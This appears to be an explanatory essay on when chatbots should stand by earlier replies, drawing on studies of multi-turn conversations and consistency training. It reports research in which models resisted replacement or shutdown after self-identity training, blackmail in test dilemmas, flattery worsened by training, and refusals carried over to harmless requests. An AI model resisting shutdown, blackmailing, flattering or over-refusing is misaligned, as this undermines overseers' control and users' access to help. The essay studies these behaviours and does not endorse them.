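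Hao and Ho tested the other half of the constitution's reasoning, that a model's understanding of itself affects its conduct. They trained each version of their models on 1,200 short dialogues about what "I" refers to, with every preference, intention and value judgement removed. Models that learned to identify with their weights then rejected a proposal to replace and delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than before. Models that learned to identify with the running process rejected a proposal to end it 52 points more often. Resistance to other changes mostly stayed the same or fell.

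Training can also make a model's self-description less accurate, even when accuracy was the aim. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) trained models to predict their own behaviour and found that the training changed that behaviour, so a Llama model's predictions partly described how it had behaved before the training.

None of these experiments tests the constitution's example of professional help, which begins with a rule about conduct. The training material in both main studies implied or stated beliefs about the self. Researchers could train one copy of a model to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation and another to do so only when it would benefit the user. If the first copy then protected itself at the user's expense in unrelated tasks, such as when it had to report a mistake in its own code, that would support Anthropic's prediction.

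Some of Anthropic's results suggest that narrow training doesn't always spread so far. *Teaching Claude why* reports that training Claude Sonnet 4.5 on invented ethical dilemmas brought its rate of blackmail close to zero in similar tests. But in situations far from those in its training, the model still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models.

Anthropic achieved the same improvement with one twenty-eighth as much training material by using examples in which Claude gave advice on difficult situations instead of facing the dilemmas itself. The resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of behaviour. The two sets of examples may differ in other ways, such as how fully Claude explains its reasons. Still, if training worked mainly by habituation, practice at acting well in a dilemma should have generalised at least as well as practice at giving advice.

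## When a model should stand by its earlier words

Developers have to decide how consistent they want a model to be within a conversation. A chatbot is unreliable if it abandons an agreed plan halfway through a task, or if it repeats a mistake because it made the same one earlier.

### Promises, judgements and refusals

Suppose a chatbot is helping someone plan a trip abroad. It agrees to keep the total cost under $2,000, tells the traveller they don't need a visa, and declines to write a fake doctor's note to get a refund on an earlier booking. These three replies call for different kinds of consistency.

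A chatbot that agrees to keep a traveller's spending under a limit has made a promise. The traveller may stop checking the total as a result, so the chatbot should stay under the limit or ask before going over it. The traveller can release the chatbot from the promise at any time.

The visa answer is a judgement, and repeating it doesn't help the traveller if it is wrong. The earlier answer may be some evidence, especially if the model reasoned carefully before giving it, but the model should give it up for a better reason, such as a notice on the consulate's website. The model shouldn't give it up because of pressure alone, or because of worthless advice of the kind that often swayed Gemma in the latitude experiment.

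A model's refusal should extend only to other requests that the same reason applies to. If a chatbot declines to forge a note because the note would deceive an airline, that reason also applies to a fake police report, but not to an honest letter asking for a refund.

### A harmless request after a justified refusal

If the traveller next asks how long refunds usually take, the chatbot should answer as it would in a fresh conversation. The case is harder if the traveller asks what a doctor's note normally contains. Most people who ask this have an innocent purpose, but this traveller may be trying to get the forged note piece by piece.

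Some extra caution is reasonable here because of the traveller's first request. If the refusal were deleted, the request for a fake note would still be in the conversation and would still be a reason for care. The chatbot's earlier refusal is not a good reason for caution by itself. So the earlier request may have justified some of the carry-over that Jordan found on borderline requests, but refusing to check a bank balance after refusing something harmful is much harder to defend.

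### A wrong answer that the user has already used

Now suppose the traveller has bought a non-refundable flight because the chatbot said no visa was needed. The chatbot then finds that a visa is required and takes three weeks. It has to change its judgement, but the traveller's reliance on the first answer still matters. It should say that the earlier answer was wrong, then help work out whether the visa can arrive in time and whether the flight can be moved. If it gave correct advice from then on without mentioning the error, the traveller might not notice the contradiction until it was too late.

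If a user has relied on a model's factual error, the model should correct it, and the user's reliance is a reason to announce the correction. When no fact is at stake, reliance can be a reason to keep an earlier choice. If a chatbot misspelled a column name in a spreadsheet and the user has since copied the name into ten other files, the chatbot should keep using the misspelling until the user agrees to change it everywhere.

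### The authority of an assistant message

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by their source. Root rules that nobody can override come first, then instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, then default guidelines. Assistant messages come last, with "No Authority", alongside quoted text and the output of software tools. Under the spec, the model also shouldn't let its own earlier messages influence how it interprets higher-level principles. If a user coaxes a chatbot into saying it will answer anything from now on, that statement doesn't bind it.

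Giving assistant messages authority would also be unsafe, because anyone able to insert a reply could forge a promise.

This wording comes from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates in December 2025 and August 2026, and neither summary mentions a change to the authority of assistant messages. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still places the ranking, called the chain of command, at the core of the Model Spec.

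An agreed plan can still bind the model under these rules. When the traveller replies "Yes, keep it under $2,000", the limit becomes a user instruction and applies until a later user message replaces it. In September 2025, OpenAI also added a principle that agents should act only within a scope the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, including the costs. A promise therefore binds the model because the user agreed to it, not because the model made it. If the user relied on a promise without replying to it, whether it binds the model depends on how broadly one reads "implicitly".

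The ranking is much less helpful for judgements, because it determines which instructions apply. "You don't need a visa" is a claim, which a model can treat as evidence without obeying it. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave as the document describes.

### The case for training models to be consistent

In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should train models for self-consistency. Ordinary training scores each reply separately, but some faults only show up when replies are compared. For example, a chatbot might praise a poem when the user claims to have written it and criticise the same poem when the user says a rival did, though each reply could look reasonable alone.

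They propose scoring sets of replies together. In the simplest version, a pair of replies scores 0 if the replies are related as they should be and −1 if they aren't. The two verdicts on the poem should match, because the author's identity is irrelevant to its quality. Other replies should change together: a model that learns a bridge has closed should also stop recommending routes across it. Training would then maximise a combined objective:

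objective = ordinary training score + *λ* × average consistency score

The number *λ* (lambda) sets how much consistency counts in the objective. If 30 percent of pairs are inconsistent, the average consistency score is −0.3, so a *λ* of 2 lowers the objective by 0.6.

Training a model to be consistent is attractive mainly because checking whether two replies agree is often easier than specifying the right reply, and may not require knowing the right answer. The same method could train a model to describe its own behavior accurately, which would make it easier to audit.

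Pres and colleagues also describe three risks. A model could avoid contradicting itself by giving only vague, cautious answers. It could become rigid when the context should change its reply. It could also be consistently wrong, and they cite research by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made flattery worse in models built to study it. They would therefore combine consistency with ordinary training for useful and specific answers, and they don't want models to be perfectly consistent.

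Most of their examples compare separate conversations, and the argument can count against standing by an earlier reply. Suppose a chatbot repeats that no visa is needed because it said so ten minutes ago, but would say one is required if given the same facts in a fresh conversation. Its repeated answer contradicts its own best judgement. The earlier answer is as irrelevant to visa law as the poet's identity is to the poem, so training for this kind of consistency should teach the chatbot to revise it. The spending limit is different because the traveller's agreement is a relevant difference between the two conversations.

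### Tasks that arrive in pieces

The strongest evidence against a model relying on its earlier replies comes from tasks that users explain gradually. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them over several turns. Fifteen models performed 39 percent worse on average across six kinds of task than when they received everything at once. Most of the drop came from lower reliability, and a smaller part from a fall in the models' best performance. Laban and Hayashi conclude that a model that goes wrong doesn't recover. Typically, it answers before it has all the facts, fills the gaps with assumptions, and keeps those assumptions after the facts arrive.

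Newer models still do worse when a task arrives in pieces. Before replacing models' earlier replies with "Acknowledged", Li and colleagues measured this loss in five models. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points and Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, compared with 19.3 for the older GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for the small Qwen3-14B. A higher score with full instructions didn't guarantee a smaller loss, since Grok 4.5 scored highest with them but lost more than GPT-5.6 Luna.

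The models' own replies seem to account for only a small part of the average loss, since replacing them recovered 2.7 of the 18.6 points lost. But on tasks with a right or wrong result, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures into successes (51 percent) and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures (15 percent). Some of these results would probably have changed on a second run anyway. Four of the five models improved on average, while DeepSeek V3.2 lost 14.9 points without its earlier replies.

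Dropping the oldest replies wouldn't solve the problem either. When Li and colleagues replaced one reply at a time in conversations that had gone badly, the benefit was almost unrelated to how far the reply was from the final question.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They argue that the models can do the tasks but misread what the user intends, and they report that a method based on this idea substantially reduces the loss. Such misreading would explain why removing the earlier replies recovers so little on average. The two explanations are compatible, because a model that misreads an incomplete request will often write its misreading into its reply, where it can affect the next reply.

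### Real conversations without the earlier replies

The simulated users in these experiments never change the subject, whereas real users often do. Huang and colleagues collected 350 real conversations of five to ten rounds and had GPT-5 classify the messages after the first. It classified 36.4 percent as new requests that made sense without the earlier conversation, 30.5 percent as follow-ups with specific feedback, such as "Use Python instead of Java for the code example", and 33.1 percent as follow-ups without such feedback, such as "Reflect on your response".

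Four models then answered the messages with either the full history or a reduced one, and GPT-5 judged which answer was better. The table shows in how many of the four models the reduced history did about as well as the full one, counting small gaps as ties:

| What the model could see | Quality | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| User messages and one-sentence summaries of replies | 3 | 4 |
| Only the last exchange and the new message | 3 | 4 |
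| User messages without the replies | 1 | 2 |
| Only the new message | 0 | 0 |

Removing the model's earlier replies made little difference on new requests and did the most harm on follow-ups. Even on follow-ups, the judge preferred the answer written without those replies about 30 percent of the time for GPT-5.2 and about 40 percent for the much smaller Qwen3-4B.

Some messages depend entirely on an earlier reply. One user had asked for references and then wrote, "The second one is not working." Without its list in context, a model can't identify which reference the user means. In another conversation, a user who had received a long piece of code later asked for a different function. The model kept adapting its old code when it had the full history, but it wrote the new function when it had one-sentence summaries instead.

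In these real conversations, Huang and colleagues found errors or habits carried over from earlier replies in 14.3 percent of GPT-5.2's turns and 39 percent of conversations. Most often, the model kept following an assumption from an earlier reply after the user had corrected it or asked for something else. When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and regenerated the affected turns, all 96 cases in the three most common categories disappeared.

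This shows that the conversation's length didn't cause the errors, but the perfect result is less impressive than it looks. A model can't carry over a false fact from a reply that is no longer in the conversation. The researchers also regenerated only turns that had gone wrong, and some of those would probably have gone right on a second attempt with the same history.

The earlier replies in the main comparison also came from the chatbots that users had talked to, not from the models being tested. When the history contained each model's own replies instead, two of the four models gave better answers without those replies, while GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-4B still did better with them.

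### Training against self-anchored drift

Developers can also try to teach a model to rely less on its early guesses. In *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe what they call self-anchored drift, in which a model makes unsupported assumptions while it has only part of the information, and those assumptions later distort its final answer. Their remedy uses two copies of a model. The teacher, whose weights stay fixed, reads the complete task in one prompt. The student reads the same information spread over a conversation that includes its own earlier replies.

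The student writes a final answer. At each token of that answer, both copies give probabilities for what should come next, and training adjusts the student to reduce the mismatch:

mismatch = sum over possible tokens of *p* × ln(*p* / *q*)

Here *p* is the student's probability for a token and *q* is the teacher's. Suppose the student guessed 18 early in the conversation, but the full information makes 24 correct. The student now gives "18" a probability of 80 percent and "24" 20 percent, while the teacher gives them 10 and 90 percent. The mismatch is 0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.1) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.9), or about 1.36. If training moves the student to 30 and 70 percent, the mismatch falls to about 0.15, and it reaches zero when the two copies agree. The formula penalises the student most for giving a high probability to a token that the teacher gives a low probability, and an early guess tends to cause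 this kind of mismatch.

The teacher receives the same information as the student in a cleaner form, with nothing added, so the student learns to give the answer it could already have given without its earlier replies.

Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 6,000 mathematics conversations. Its accuracy rose from 66.0 to 82.5 percent on mathematics problems revealed in pieces and stayed at 90.3 percent on complete problems. Its average score on five other kinds of task, all absent from the training, rose from 36.8 to 49.7. Ordinary training on final answers from the same conversations left accuracy on the mathematics problems revealed in pieces at 66.0 percent. The benefit varied between models, and Qwen3-4B gained only 1.6 points on mathematics.

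They also gave the model complete problems along with a wrong number, which appeared either in a solution in the assistant's turn or in a hint from the user. These are the percentages of problems it then solved:

| Added text | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 90.3 |
| Wrong solution in the assistant's turn | 33.0 | 89.3 |
| Wrong hint from the user | 63.1 | 88.3 |

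Before training, a wrong number lowered the model's score by 57 points when it came in a solution that seemed to be the model's own, and by 27 points when it came in a hint from the user. The difference looks like a commitment effect, but a solution may be more persuasive than a hint whoever gives it. After training, neither had much influence.

The training applies only to the final answer, which the model gives after all the information has arrived. It doesn't teach a model to ask a question instead of guessing, and it can't correct an error that the teacher also makes.

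### What each remedy loses

Starting a fresh conversation removes the wrong visa answer, but also the spending limit and everything the traveller has said. It works best for new, self-contained requests, which made up more than a third of the messages in Huang and colleagues' sample. For the rest, the user has to supply the missing background.

Removing only the model's replies leaves the traveller's instruction "Yes, keep it under $2,000" intact. But if the chatbot proposed the limit and the traveller answered "Yes, do that", the conversation no longer shows what the traveller agreed to. The model also can't tell the traveller that its visa answer was wrong, because that answer is no longer in the conversation. Summaries avoid some of these losses if they record the promise and the answer, but they can't preserve the exact wording of a contract or a program.

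Software can also decide case by case whether to keep a model's earlier replies in its context. Huang and colleagues trained a small program to predict when GPT-5.2 would need them. With this program, GPT-5.2 kept over 99 percent of its full-history performance while using 87 percent of the text, although the individual predictions were not very accurate. Because the program chose based on the expected quality of the next answer, it may not keep a promise that won't matter until ten turns later.

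Restating the task means gathering the current requirements into one message. In Lin and colleagues' mathematics test, Qwen3-8B solved 87.4 percent of problems when it received all the parts of a problem together, compared with 66.0 percent when it received them over several turns. The user can include the spending limit and leave out the visa answer, but anything the user forgets is lost. Restating works less well if the old replies stay in view. A prompt to reset before answering raised accuracy only to 72.8 percent. For a promise, though, repeating it within the same conversation may be enough, much as reminders slow persona drift.

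Training keeps the whole transcript and requires no effort from the user, but only someone who can change the model's weights can use it. It also has a possible drawback that is harder to notice. The student learns to answer as if it had never replied before, which is right for a mathematics problem, but a chatbot should stand by a spending limit that it proposed itself. Removing the shared yes-or-no direction from a network has the same drawback, since it doesn't distinguish a promise from a guess. Lin and colleagues did not test whether a model trained this way would keep to agreed plans.

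A broader training set could include conversations in which the model should keep an earlier agreement, as well as ones in which it should correct a mistake. It would also need conversations in which the user has already acted on the model's mistake, where a correct reply has to take its earlier output into account.
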